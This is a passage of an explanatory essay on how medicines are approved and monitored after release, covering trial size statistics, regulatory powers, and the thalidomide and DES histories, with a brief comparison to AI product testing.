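# Medical harms discovered after approval, and whether AI has a comparable safeguard

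## How medicines are approved and watched afterwards

Companies test medicines, vaccines and implants before doctors may use them, but some of these products later turn out to injure or kill people. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites and the medical literature and found 407 medicinal products that makers or regulators had taken off the market somewhere in the world. Deaths were a recorded reason for withdrawing 95 of them between 1950 and 2013.

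Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines already in use. Like drug companies, AI companies test their products before release and learn of some harms only afterwards. Both fields therefore need a way to catch harms that testing missed, and a way to judge how well it works, but medicine has been working on this problem for much longer.

### From animal tests to approval

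In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug. A company developing a new tablet for type 2 diabetes, for example, first tests it in the laboratory and in animals to learn how it works and whether people are likely to tolerate it. The company then asks the FDA for permission to test the tablet in humans. Its application includes the animal results, manufacturing details, a trial plan and the approval of an ethics committee, which checks that volunteers will know the drug is experimental. The FDA has 30 days to object. It seldom blocks a trial outright and more often sends comments on the design, according to *Step 3*, its public guide to clinical research.

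Human testing generally runs in three phases, which may overlap. *Phases of an investigation*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), describes their purposes and rough sizes. In phase 1, researchers give the tablet to 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and raise the dose while recording what the body does with the drug and which side effects appear. Phase 2 is the first controlled test of whether the drug works and what its common short-term side effects are, usually in no more than several hundred people with diabetes. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients and supplies most of the safety data, as well as the information doctors will read on the label.

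According to the FDA, phase 1 lasts several months, phase 2 up to two years and phase 3 one to four years. About 70% of drugs get through the first phase, 33% of those get through the second, and 25 to 30% of the remainder get through the third. Together, these rates mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

If the diabetes tablet gets through its trials, the company sends all its data to the FDA in a new drug application. The agency's doctors, statisticians and chemists review the data, inspect the factory and check the proposed label, but they do not repeat the trials. This takes about ten months for a standard review and six for a priority drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*.

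The law requires "substantial evidence" before the FDA approves a drug, and for decades the agency took this to mean at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, with exceptions for rare diseases and some others. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one such trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. Confirmatory evidence can come from animal models, related drugs or knowledge of how the drug acts. Prasad and Makary concede the statistical case for two trials, since a useless drug has a chance of about 250 in 10,000 of passing one trial by luck but only about 6 in 10,000 of passing two (0.025 × 0.025). But they argue that modern biology provides other grounds for believing a result.

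In practice, the FDA had been moving toward single-study approvals for years. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed the novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. In interviews for *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The FDA released the detailed guidance as a revised draft in June 2026, with comments open until September 22, according to *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (Mondaq, 2026).

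The calculation about luck concerns false findings of benefit. A second trial also puts more people on the drug under close observation. Dropping it leaves more of the search for harm until after approval, unless the single trial is enlarged to make up for it. Prasad and Makary pair their change with a plan to collect better data on drugs and devices already in use. They also point out that the FDA approved many products under the two-trial default that later turned out to have serious safety problems. That is true, but it is a reason for closer watching after approval rather than less testing before it.

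### What approval means

Approval is a judgement that a drug's benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for its intended patients. It does not certify that the drug is safe. The FDA's *Development & Approval Process* states, "All drugs have risks", and how much risk reviewers accept depends on the illness. A drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment can be approved despite side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. For some serious conditions, the FDA also grants accelerated approval based on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

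*Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* (Singh and Loke, 2012) describes the test that drugs like the diabetes tablet then had to pass before approval. The company's trials had to rule out an increase of more than 80% in heart attacks and similar events, so a drug that raised the risk by 30% could still pass. This check was stricter than most drugs faced, and it covered a harm that regulators already had in mind. Regulators can account for a harm that nobody has thought of only as part of their general uncertainty about a drug. An archived FDA explainer from 2012 calls the approval decision a "judgment call" and says that the agency must revisit it throughout the drug's life.

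### What regulators can do afterwards

Three US laws built this system. Since 1938, companies have had to show that a drug is safe before selling it. Congress passed the second law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused deaths and birth defects in Europe. It strengthened the safety rules and required companies to prove that their drugs work. Modern drug surveillance also grew out of the thalidomide disaster. The third law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, dealt with drugs already on sale. It gave the FDA power to order new studies and label changes and to impose programmes for managing risk, according to the law firm Sills Cummis (2007). The power to order studies took effect on March 25, 2008, according to the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. Until then, the agency could withdraw an approval but relied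 on companies to add new safety information to labels voluntarily (DIA Global Forum, *Around the Globe*).

The main actions now open in the United States run roughly from mild to severe:

| Action | Effect | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Postmarket study | The maker investigates a possible harm after approval | The FDA, at approval or later if new safety information appears |
| Label change | Doctors and patients see a new side effect, warning or contraindication (a reason not to use the drug) | The FDA; the maker can also propose it |
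| Boxed warning | The label carries the FDA's most prominent kind of warning | The FDA, through the same power over labels |
| Restricted distribution | Only certified prescribers, pharmacies or patients can obtain the drug | The FDA, usually under a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) |
| Voluntary withdrawal | The maker stops selling the drug | The maker |
| Withdrawal of approval | The maker loses the right to sell the drug | The FDA, after notice and the chance of a hearing |
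| Immediate suspension | Approval stops at once and a hearing follows | The Secretary of Health and Human Services |

When the FDA orders a label change, the maker has 30 days to submit new wording or argue that the label needs no change, and the FDA undertakes to answer within 15 days, according to RAPS's *New FDA Guidance Explains Process*. Withdrawing a drug against the maker's will takes longer. The FDA must notify the company of its grounds, for instance that experience with the drug shows it to be unsafe, and offer a hearing under the procedure in the eCFR. Only a finding of "imminent hazard to the public health" avoids that wait. The statute, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), reserves this finding for the Secretary, who is a cabinet member, or for the acting Secretary in the Secretary's absence, so the FDA cannot make it itself.

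European regulators have a similar set of tools. According to Onakpoya and colleagues, a regulator can require the licence holder to add a reaction, warning or contraindication to set sections of the product information, amend a safety study or risk management plan, or write to doctors directly. As a last resort, the regulator can suspend or revoke the licence. The boxed warning is specific to the United States. In both places, a company may act before the regulator compels it to, and several measures can run at once. The power to order these measures does not guarantee that doctors will prescribe differently.

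The law is vaguer about when to use these powers. For a warning, the FDA needs "reasonable evidence of a causal association", a phrase that Singh and Loke consider open to interpretation. Onakpoya and colleagues found no well-established criteria for withdrawal. Both decisions therefore depend heavily on how people interpret the data.

### How to read a risk

The background rate is how often an illness occurs in similar people who do not use the medicine. If one such person in 100,000 has liver failure each year, then 200,000 users of a harmless medicine will still have about two cases a year.

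A safety signal is information that suggests a product may cause a harm and is strong enough to justify checking. If the background rate predicts two cases of liver failure among those 200,000 users, ten cases would be a signal. They would not yet be proof, because the users may differ from other people in some way that affects the liver.

Relative risk is the rate of a harm among users of a drug divided by the rate among comparable non-users, while absolute risk is the share of people who suffer it. In PROactive, a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone, 14 of 2,605 patients on the drug (0.54%) developed bladder cancer, against 5 of 2,633 in the comparison group (0.19%), according to Singh and Loke. The relative risk was 2.83, close to a tripling, but the absolute difference was about 0.35 percentage points, or three to four extra cases for every 1,000 patients. The relative risk is more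 useful for judging whether the drug causes the cancer, and the absolute difference for deciding whether a particular patient should take it.

With so few cases, neither figure is firm. The 95% confidence interval, the range of relative risks reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.02 to 7.85, or from almost no increase to nearly eight times the risk. The count also depended on a judgement about which tumours to include. The trial's investigators had at first set aside 11 tumours that appeared within a year of the start, eight of them in the pioglitazone group, because they thought the drug could not plausibly have caused cancer so soon. That left six cases in the pioglitazone group and three in the other. Singh and Loke object that a year may well be long enough for a drug to speed up a cancer, and they note that animal studies had linked pioglitazone to bladder cancer before approval.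 They also say that the trial had supplied conclusive proof by 2005, about five years before anyone warned patients. That claim seems too strong given the lower limit of 1.02, but the result certainly deserved checking.

Confounding is a misleading association that arises because users and non-users of a drug already differed in their risk. Suppose that 2% of people with mild diabetes and 6% of people with severe diabetes have a heart attack over some period, whichever drug they take. If four in five users of drug A have mild disease and four in five users of drug B have severe disease, then 2.8% of A's users and 5.2% of B's will have heart attacks, and B will look nearly twice as dangerous although neither drug affects the heart. Singh and Loke describe this problem with real diabetes drugs. Doctors tended to prescribe metformin early and to keep pioglitazone and the related drug rosiglitazone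 for patients whose diabetes was poorly controlled, so a plain comparison with metformin was biased against the later drugs. Comparing pioglitazone with rosiglitazone was fairer, because doctors had no obvious reason to give sicker patients one rather than the other.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence of a missed harm often begins with a case report, one doctor's account of one patient or a few. A case-control study goes further by comparing how many people with the illness, and how many without it, used the drug. In a case series, doctors collect patients with the same unusual damage. Heart scans or other examinations can then show how common that damage is among users who feel well. Spontaneous reports are accounts of suspected side effects that doctors, patients and companies send in outside any study. These reports cover a very wide range of events, but they are poor at measuring risk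 because nobody knows how many people took the drug without trouble.

Randomised trials can continue after approval. Chance decides who gets the drug, so the groups start out alike, which removes most confounding. A meta-analysis can combine several trials that are individually too small. Health records cover far more people, including the old and the sick whom trials often leave out, but they bring confounding back. For implants, a registry lists everyone who received one and follows them over time. Death and addiction statistics are the least precise source, because they count harm across a whole population and do not by themselves link a death to a prescription.

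Which kind of monitoring works best depends mainly on the illness's background rate, which is how often it occurs without the drug. If a drug causes an illness that is otherwise very rare, a handful of case reports may be enough to reveal the link. If it causes heart attacks in 65-year-olds, each doctor sees a heart attack that seems ordinary for the patient's age, and the excess shows only when researchers compare large groups.

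## What a trial is too small, too short or too narrow to show

If a company gives a new drug to 3,000 people and none of them develops liver failure, the drug may still cause it in some users. This result only limits how common that harm can plausibly be.

### When no patient has the harm

If a drug harms a share *p* of its users, each patient has a 1 − *p* chance of avoiding the harm, and all *n* patients in a trial avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If none is harmed, the 95% upper limit on the risk is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. A higher risk would produce at least one case in more than 95% of such trials. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 patients, the limit is 1 in 1,000.

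In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the surgeons had reported a patient losing a limb or dying from a major blood vessel injury. The risk could still have been 4 in 1,000 in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 users. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, the chance that none of them has liver failure is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. If 10 million people then take the drug, about 1,000 will have liver failure. The company would need 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and its doctors would still have to suspect that the drug caused it.

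The upper limit is not an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using it as a cautious estimate can lead to errors in later calculations, and that people should combine the trial's result with what they already know. If ten closely related drugs each cause liver failure in about 1 in 50,000 users, a trial of 100 people with no cases is no reason to plan for a risk of 3%. Earlier knowledge helps less with a harm nobody has imagined, because there is little of it.

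### When the illness is already common

The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) treats severe liver injury and aplastic anaemia (failure of the bone marrow) as warning signs even without a comparison group, because researchers would expect essentially no cases in a trial of any feasible size. By contrast, they can detect a rise in heart attacks only by comparing large groups.

The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

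*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate without the drug and *p*₂ the rate with it. Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If the drug raises yearly heart attacks from 0.5% to 0.75%, the bracket comes to about 0.0124 and the divisor to 0.00000625, so the trial needs about 15,600 people per group, followed for a year. Researchers would expect about 78 heart attacks in the group without the drug and 117 in the group with it.

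In a trial with 1,500 people per group, researchers would expect eleven heart attacks among people taking the drug and seven or eight in the other group. They would have only about a 14% chance of getting a statistically significant result. Among 10 million users, this drug would cause 25,000 extra heart attacks a year, far more than the 1,000 cases of liver failure in the earlier example.

Published calculations give similar results. In *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013) calculated that confirming the suspected heart attack risk of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone would take roughly 30,000 people per group, assuming 36 heart attacks per 10,000 patients and a relative risk of 1.43.

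### Gaps that more patients would not fill

Some harms take longer to appear than the trial lasts. Ingenol mebutate (Picato), a gel for patches of sun-damaged skin, went on sale in Europe in 2012 after 1,165 people had used it in trials, none for more than three days. It left the market in 2020 because of a higher rate of skin cancer among users, according to Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*. Trials with ten times as many patients would not have helped much unless researchers had followed them long enough to see the cancers.

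Other harms fall mainly on people whom the trials left out. Many smokers have heart disease or a psychiatric illness, but Singh and Loke report that trials of varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking, largely excluded both groups. A later meta-analysis of 14 trials found that serious heart problems were more common among people taking the drug, although researchers have disputed such findings. Trials also usually leave out pregnant women. RAPS reported that ICH, the body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common testing standards, opened a consultation in 2025 on a draft guideline for including them.

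Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug off-label, meaning for an illness or age group, or at a dose, that the approval does not cover. The trials may then provide little evidence about the risk to those patients.

No trial is large enough to test every combination of drugs that patients might take. If 2% of 1,500 trial patients also take a particular blood thinner, only 30 people have taken both drugs, and even if none of them has a bad reaction, the upper limit on the reaction rate is still about 10%. The FDA therefore advises companies to study a limited number of likely combinations, and it accepts that even a well-run programme will miss some interactions.

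A surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure such as blood sugar, lets a company show a benefit with fewer patients and in less time, but a smaller, shorter trial is also less likely to reveal harm. The surrogate can also mislead. Singh and Loke cite three large trials in which intensive blood sugar control brought no cardiovascular benefit, and in one of them more patients died under the intensive treatment.

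Finally, researchers can miss a harm because they never ask about it. Patients may not mention that an antidepressant has affected their sex life or that a sedating drug has slowed their thinking, and the FDA warns that routine monitoring can miss such effects entirely. Recorded events can also be hard to interpret. In trials of inhaled steroids for chronic lung disease, more patients on the steroids were recorded as having pneumonia, but the investigators had not planned to study pneumonia and had no X-rays or laboratory tests to confirm it, so some of those cases may have been flare-ups of the lung disease.

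### How large and how long trials are

ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), known as E1, is the main international standard for drugs taken for months or years to treat illnesses that are not life-threatening. ICH expects about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. It does not expect testing on this scale to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

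ICH partly explains one of the numbers in E1, though Duijnhoven and colleagues and Bouwman and colleagues both complain that E1 does not explain them. ICH notes that if none of the 100 patients treated for a year has a serious reaction, the true yearly rate is probably no more than 3% (the rule of three). It also admits that the choice of 100 is largely a judgement. The six-month group is based on evidence that most side effects first appear within a few months, though ICH concedes that this evidence is incomplete.

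The table applies the rule of three to E1 and to the medicines that Bouwman and colleagues studied, which the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. Orphan medicines are drugs for rare diseases.

| Group | People exposed before approval | Upper limit if no case appears |
|---|---|---|
| E1, treated for one year | 100 | 1 in 33 |
| E1, treated for six months | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| E1, total | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
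| Orphan medicines | 333 (median) | 1 in 111 |
| Cancer medicines | 588 (median) | 1 in 196 |
| All non-orphan medicines | 1,787 (median) | 1 in 596 |
| Non-orphan medicines for long-term use | 2,253 (median) | 1 in 751 |
| Vaccines | 9,772 (median) | 1 in 3,257 |

These limits are generous, because the medians include healthy volunteers and people who took a single dose.

For non-orphan medicines, the median number of patients studied before approval has changed little in decades. It was 1,480 in the late 1980s, according to a British study cited by Duijnhoven and colleagues, and 1,708 for European approvals from 2000 to 2010. Across all medicines, however, the yearly median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017. Bouwman and colleagues attribute the fall to more drugs for rare diseases and narrowly defined groups of patients, and to faster routes to approval.

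They also report that the share of long-term medicines falling short of E1 rose from 20% to 46% between the two periods. That comparison is unsound because the two studies treated missing data differently. Many public files omit the number of patients who took the drug for six months. Bouwman and colleagues counted medicines with this gap as falling short, whereas Duijnhoven and colleagues had assumed that they complied. Applying the older assumption to the newer data gives about 19%, so the apparent rise may come almost entirely from the change in counting.

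In the United States, the individual trials behind approvals have become larger and longer. Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, found that the median pivotal trial, the kind on which the FDA bases its decision, treated 277 patients for 11 weeks in 1995–1997 and 467 patients for 24 weeks in 2015–2017. But the share of approved uses supported by at least two such trials fell from 81% to 53%, and the total number of patients studied for each approved use did not change significantly. In 2015–2017, 59% of the trials used a surrogate endpoint, and fewer than half of the approved uses were supported by a trial lasting six months or longer.

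Accelerated approvals are based on far fewer patients. The median for those granted between 2009 and 2018 was 164, according to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*.

Neither European study found a significant link between the size of a drug's trials and whether it later left the market, and in both the withdrawn drugs had gone through somewhat larger trials. This is weak evidence against larger trials, because Duijnhoven and colleagues had only six withdrawn or suspended drugs to examine, and 41 of the 42 withdrawals in the later study were for commercial reasons. Nearly all the trials were also too small to reveal either the liver failure or the heart attacks in the examples above.

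### Invisible harms and disregarded harms

A harm is invisible if no trial the company could realistically have run would have shown it, and disregarded if the excess was already in the data but people explained it away. Liver failure in 1 of 10,000 users would usually be invisible. The bladder tumours in the pioglitazone trial, which investigators set aside because they had appeared within a year, may be a disregarded harm. The heart attacks in trials of the painkiller rofecoxib are a better-known candidate. Varenicline fits neither description, since its maker could have enrolled more smokers with heart disease.

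Invisible and disregarded harms need different remedies. Finding an invisible harm requires watching patients after approval. When a harm has been disregarded, someone without a stake in the drug needs to examine the existing data. A larger trial helps less in the second case, because people can explain away its results too.

Investigators do have a reasonable defence, because if they compare 100 unrelated side effects between two groups, about five will differ "significantly" by luck alone. Treating all five as real would condemn many harmless drugs, and the one that turned out to be real looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. Singh and Loke still want researchers to look into any substantial imbalance, even in an outcome they had not planned to study. They point out that in a blinded trial, where neither doctors nor patients know who is taking the drug, careless recording should affect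 both groups equally, which tends to hide a difference rather than create one. They also object to treating the lack of a significant difference as proof of safety when the trial was too small to find one. Their advice seems right, as long as researchers look into an imbalance without assuming that the drug caused it.

### What larger trials would cost

The main objection to larger trials is that they would delay useful drugs. Suppose a heart drug would prevent one death a year in every 1,000 patients, and a million people would take it. Each year of delay would mean 1,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented. If the drug also killed 1 in 10,000 users a year and was approved before anyone knew this, it would cause 100 deaths a year but still be well worth having. Larger trials also need more volunteers. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics Preceding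 Approval* estimates that about 12,200 patients already enter pre-approval trials for every cancer drug the FDA approves.

The objection is much weaker when a drug offers little benefit. If the drug relieves a minor symptom and a safe alternative exists, patients lose little by waiting. ICH and the FDA both say a larger safety database may be appropriate when the benefit is small or uncertain, or when the users are healthy. The FDA says the same when a safe and effective alternative is already on sale. Judgements about what is feasible can also change. After the first rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, proved to cause bowel obstruction, makers of later ones ran much larger trials.

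Duijnhoven and colleagues accept that 60,000-person trials before approval are unrealistic, but they want 1,000 to 1,500 patients followed long term. If 1,000 people took a drug for a year without a serious reaction, the upper limit on the rate of such reactions would fall from 3% to 0.3%. A trial of that size would still miss most of the harms discussed here, so they would leave the rest for studies after approval to find. Those studies protect patients only if companies carry them out, and Duijnhoven and colleagues cite a US review which found that companies often made slow progress on them or none.

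## Case reports and case-control studies: thalidomide and diethylstilbestrol

Doctors who start from a handful of patients with an unusual condition can sometimes find a harm that trials were too small to show. They did so with thalidomide and diethylstilbestrol (DES), two drugs that pregnant women took.

### Why a few cases can be enough

Suppose 100,000 people take a new drug, and a certain illness normally affects 1 in a million people a year. If the drug doesn't cause the illness, doctors should see about one case among its users every ten years. The chance of three or more in a single year is about 1 in 6,500. Now suppose the drug causes, in a year, three extra cases of an illness that normally affects 1 in 100 people. About 1,000 users would have had that illness anyway, and luck can easily move that number by 60, so nobody would notice three more.

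The patients must also have something unusual in common. If 90% of people take a certain painkiller, there is a 73% chance that any three patients have all taken it. If only 1% take it, the chance is one in a million.

Even then, a cluster may be due to chance, because with thousands of hospitals and thousands of illnesses, a few doctors will see strange clusters by luck. Researchers can check with a case-control study, which compares past use of the drug among people with and without the illness. They do not have to follow a large group for years, so the method is efficient for studying rare illnesses.

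However, researchers doing a case-control study need some idea of what to ask about, and people who are ill may try harder to remember than people who are well. Researchers also can't tell from this method alone how many users of a drug will fall ill, because they choose how many sick and healthy people to include.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in West Germany in October 1957 as a sedative called Contergan. It reached 46 countries under various names, and advertisements called it completely safe, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*. Many women took it for morning sickness.

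Thalidomide had not passed modern trials. *The History of Thalidomide* reports that animal tests had suggested the drug was safe, but that nobody had given it to pregnant animals before people began taking it. Researchers produced the malformations in rats and rabbits within five months of the drug's withdrawal. Thalidomide is therefore poor evidence of how often modern testing fails, but it does show how doctors can find a harm without a trial.

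The first warning about thalidomide concerned nerve symptoms. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a letter Leslie Florence wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken the drug for eight months to two years. They had tingling in the feet and then the hands, cold extremities, leg cramps and sometimes unsteadiness. The symptoms eased when the patients stopped taking thalidomide, which was a reason to suspect it, but doctors cannot make that check with a birth defect because stopping the drug does not reverse it.

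In 1960, two German doctors, Kosenow and Pfeiffer, described a new type of malformation. Many of the affected babies had phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow close to the body on severely shortened limbs. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) reported that by 1961 the condition affected 1.7 in every 1,000 newborns in Hamburg, while other malformations had not increased. The usual rate for all malformations was around 15 per 1,000. The new cases would have raised that total only to about 17, which a maternity ward could easily have put down to chance, but they stood out because the injury was so unusual.

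Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, spent months interviewing affected families without finding a cause. On November 11, 1961, a mother mentioned that she had taken Contergan, a brand of thalidomide, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*. A week later, Lenz told a conference in Düsseldorf that 41 of 46 mothers of children with phocomelia had taken thalidomide early in pregnancy. Contergan was popular, but even if half of all pregnant women had taken it, the chance of finding 41 or more users among 46 randomly chosen mothers would be about 2 in 100 million.

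According to Sydney University Press, West Germany had thousands of affected babies, while East Germany, where the drug was not on sale, had none. A virus was therefore an unlikely cause, because it would probably have spread across the border.

Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide on November 26, after a German newspaper had named it as the likely cause, and its British licensee followed a few days later, according to MyJoyOnline. In December, the Australian obstetrician William McBride reported in *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* (McBride, 1961) that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had severe malformations. Lenz had started with malformed babies and checked whether their mothers had taken the drug, while McBride compared the malformation rate among exposed babies with the usual rate. Their agreement made coincidence a much less plausible explanation.

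Thalidomide was withdrawn only 15 days after the interview of November 11, but it had already been on sale for four years. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide, more than 5,000 of them in Germany. Nobody knows how many pregnancies ended in miscarriage. Thalidomide later returned under restricted distribution, after doctors found that it helped with a complication of leprosy.

### Kelsey's refusal and the missing American records

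Frances Oldham Kelsey, a medical reviewer at the FDA, never cleared thalidomide for sale in the United States. The Ohio company William S. Merrell had applied in late 1960 and hoped to have the drug in shops by Christmas, according to Texas Public Radio's *The U.S. has more thalidomide survivors than the government admits* (2026). Kelsey's persistence prevented a much larger disaster, but thalidomide still harmed some Americans.

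Merrell distributed thalidomide to doctors from 1959 to 1962 as part of a supposed clinical trial. Jennifer Vanderbes, who wrote a history of thalidomide in America, says in WVXU's *An Ohio company distributed a deformity-causing drug. Survivors want recognition, support* (2026) that the company distributed 5 million doses and told doctors they did not need to observe patients carefully or record what happened to them. A New York Times investigation, summarised in KHN's *Thalidomide Crisis*, found that as many as 20,000 patients received the drug in trials run by two American companies.

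The FDA formally acknowledges 17 American cases. Its former historian, John Swann, told Texas Public Radio that the true number was certainly higher, and Vanderbes estimates there may be about a hundred survivors. A bill now before Congress would recognise them and pay each one $150,000.

Missing records weaken both case reports and case-control studies. Many of these women never knew what they had taken, and doctors told some of them that it was not thalidomide. A doctor cannot report harm from a drug without knowing that the patient took it. In a case-control study, a mother who had unknowingly taken thalidomide would count as a non-user, which would make the link look weaker than it was.

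### The first reporting schemes

Lenz and McBride had each seen several cases, but a doctor who had delivered a single affected baby usually had no official body to tell and could not know that colleagues in other towns had seen the same thing. After thalidomide, governments began to collect such observations centrally. In 1964, Britain introduced its Yellow Card scheme, which asked doctors to send spontaneous reports on yellow cards to a national committee. In 1968, the World Health Organization began a pilot programme to pool reports from ten countries.

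If ten doctors each see one case of a very rare injury, none of them has much reason for alarm, but an official with all ten reports does. The reporting schemes still depend on a doctor suspecting the drug, which is fairly likely when a patient collapses an hour after an injection and much less likely when the injury appears 20 years later in the patient's child.

### DES, a drug that did not work

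Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen first made in 1938. Doctors gave it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and other complications, relying largely on studies by a Boston couple, the Smiths.

Dieckmann and colleagues tested the Smiths' treatment in a double-blind trial at the University of Chicago (*Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?*, 1953). They gave DES to 840 women and a placebo to 806, and found no effect on miscarriage, stillbirth, premature birth, newborn deaths or birth weight. Three other trials from the same period, with between 147 and 460 women, also found no benefit, according to Hoover's slides *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In-Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011).

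At the meeting where Dieckmann presented his results, Smith replied that DES had saved many babies. The defenders' one reasonable argument was that the Chicago trial had enrolled ordinary pregnant women, while the Boston studies had concentrated on women at high risk. But one of the smaller trials had enrolled diabetic women, whose pregnancies were also risky, and it found no benefit either. The argument also could not justify giving DES to every pregnant woman. Yet a 1957 advertisement that Hoover reproduces recommended it for "routine prophylaxis in ALL pregnancies", the use in which the Chicago trial had found no benefit.

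The trial data may also have shown a harm that was disregarded. In 1978, *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* reanalysed Dieckmann's published results and found more miscarriages, newborn deaths and premature births among the treated women. Hoover lists the probabilities of differences that large arising by chance as 0.04, 0.01 and 0.03. The three findings are not independent, since premature babies are more likely to die. The researchers had also compared several other outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely. Such results would justify another trial of a useful drug, but diethylstilbestrol had no demonstrated benefit, so they were a good reason to stop using it.

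DES prescribing declined after the trials but continued for almost two decades. In all, perhaps 2 million American women took the drug during pregnancy, many of them after 1953.

### Herbst's eight patients

Between 1966 and 1969, the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and his colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital saw seven young women with vaginal cancer, nearly all of whom had a rare type called clear-cell adenocarcinoma. The hospital had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. According to the epidemiologist Dick Clapp, one patient told a doctor that her mother had taken diethylstilbestrol (DES), which led the doctors to ask the other patients about it.

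Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, added an eighth patient from elsewhere and ran a case-control study. For each patient they chose four women without the cancer who had been born at the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed the mothers of all 40 women about the drugs they had taken while pregnant, as well as bleeding, earlier miscarriages, smoking, X-rays and breastfeeding.

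| | Mother took DES | Mother did not take DES |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7 | 1 |
| Controls | 0 | 32 |

If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, any seven of the 40 mothers were equally likely to be the ones who took it. There are 18,643,560 ways to choose seven mothers from 40. Eight of the 40 were patients' mothers, and there are only eight ways to choose seven of them, each leaving out one. The probability that all seven mothers who took DES would be patients' mothers is therefore 8 ÷ 18,643,560, or about 4 in 10 million.

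This calculation does not account for the matching of each patient with four controls. In seven of the eight matched groups, exactly one of the five mothers had taken DES, and by chance alone, she would be the patient's mother one time in five. The probability of that happening in all seven groups is (1/5)⁷, or 1 in 78,125, about 30 times the first figure. Even if the researchers had compared 100 factors, the chance that any of them would produce such a result would be only about 1 in 800.

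A small probability still leaves some doubt here, because Herbst had suspected DES after seeing these same patients, so the study partly reused the cases that had suggested the idea. The new information came mainly from the controls. None of their 32 mothers had taken DES, so DES was not simply a drug that every pregnant woman took.

Confounding was a more serious worry. Doctors gave DES to women who were bleeding or had miscarried before, and both problems were more common among the patients' mothers than among the controls' mothers. The troubled pregnancies, rather than DES, might have caused the cancer. Herbst and colleagues thought it more likely that these problems were linked to the cancer because they led doctors to prescribe DES. They asked for more research but advised against using the drug in pregnancy, which was sensible because the trials had found no benefit.

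Further cases soon supported these findings. A registry recorded 91 patients with similar cancers from the United States and three other countries. Its researchers obtained the histories of 66 of the patients' mothers. Of these, 49 had taken DES or a related drug, nine had taken an unidentified drug and eight had taken neither.

In 1971, the FDA warned against using DES in pregnancy. European doctors kept prescribing it to pregnant women until 1978, according to The Independent's *Victims of cancer-linked pregnancy drug to demand public inquiry into 'silent scandal'* (2026). The British authorities had long claimed to have sent doctors warning letters in 1973. The regulator now admits that nobody sent them, according to the personal injury lawyers Almond and Patel (2026), in *Calls Grow For A Public Inquiry Into DES Scandal*.

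### Daughters, sons and grandchildren

A case-control study could not show how many exposed daughters would develop the cancer, and doctors at first feared that many would. Cohort studies, which follow exposed and unexposed people over time, found that the cancer was less common than feared but that exposure was linked to other harms.

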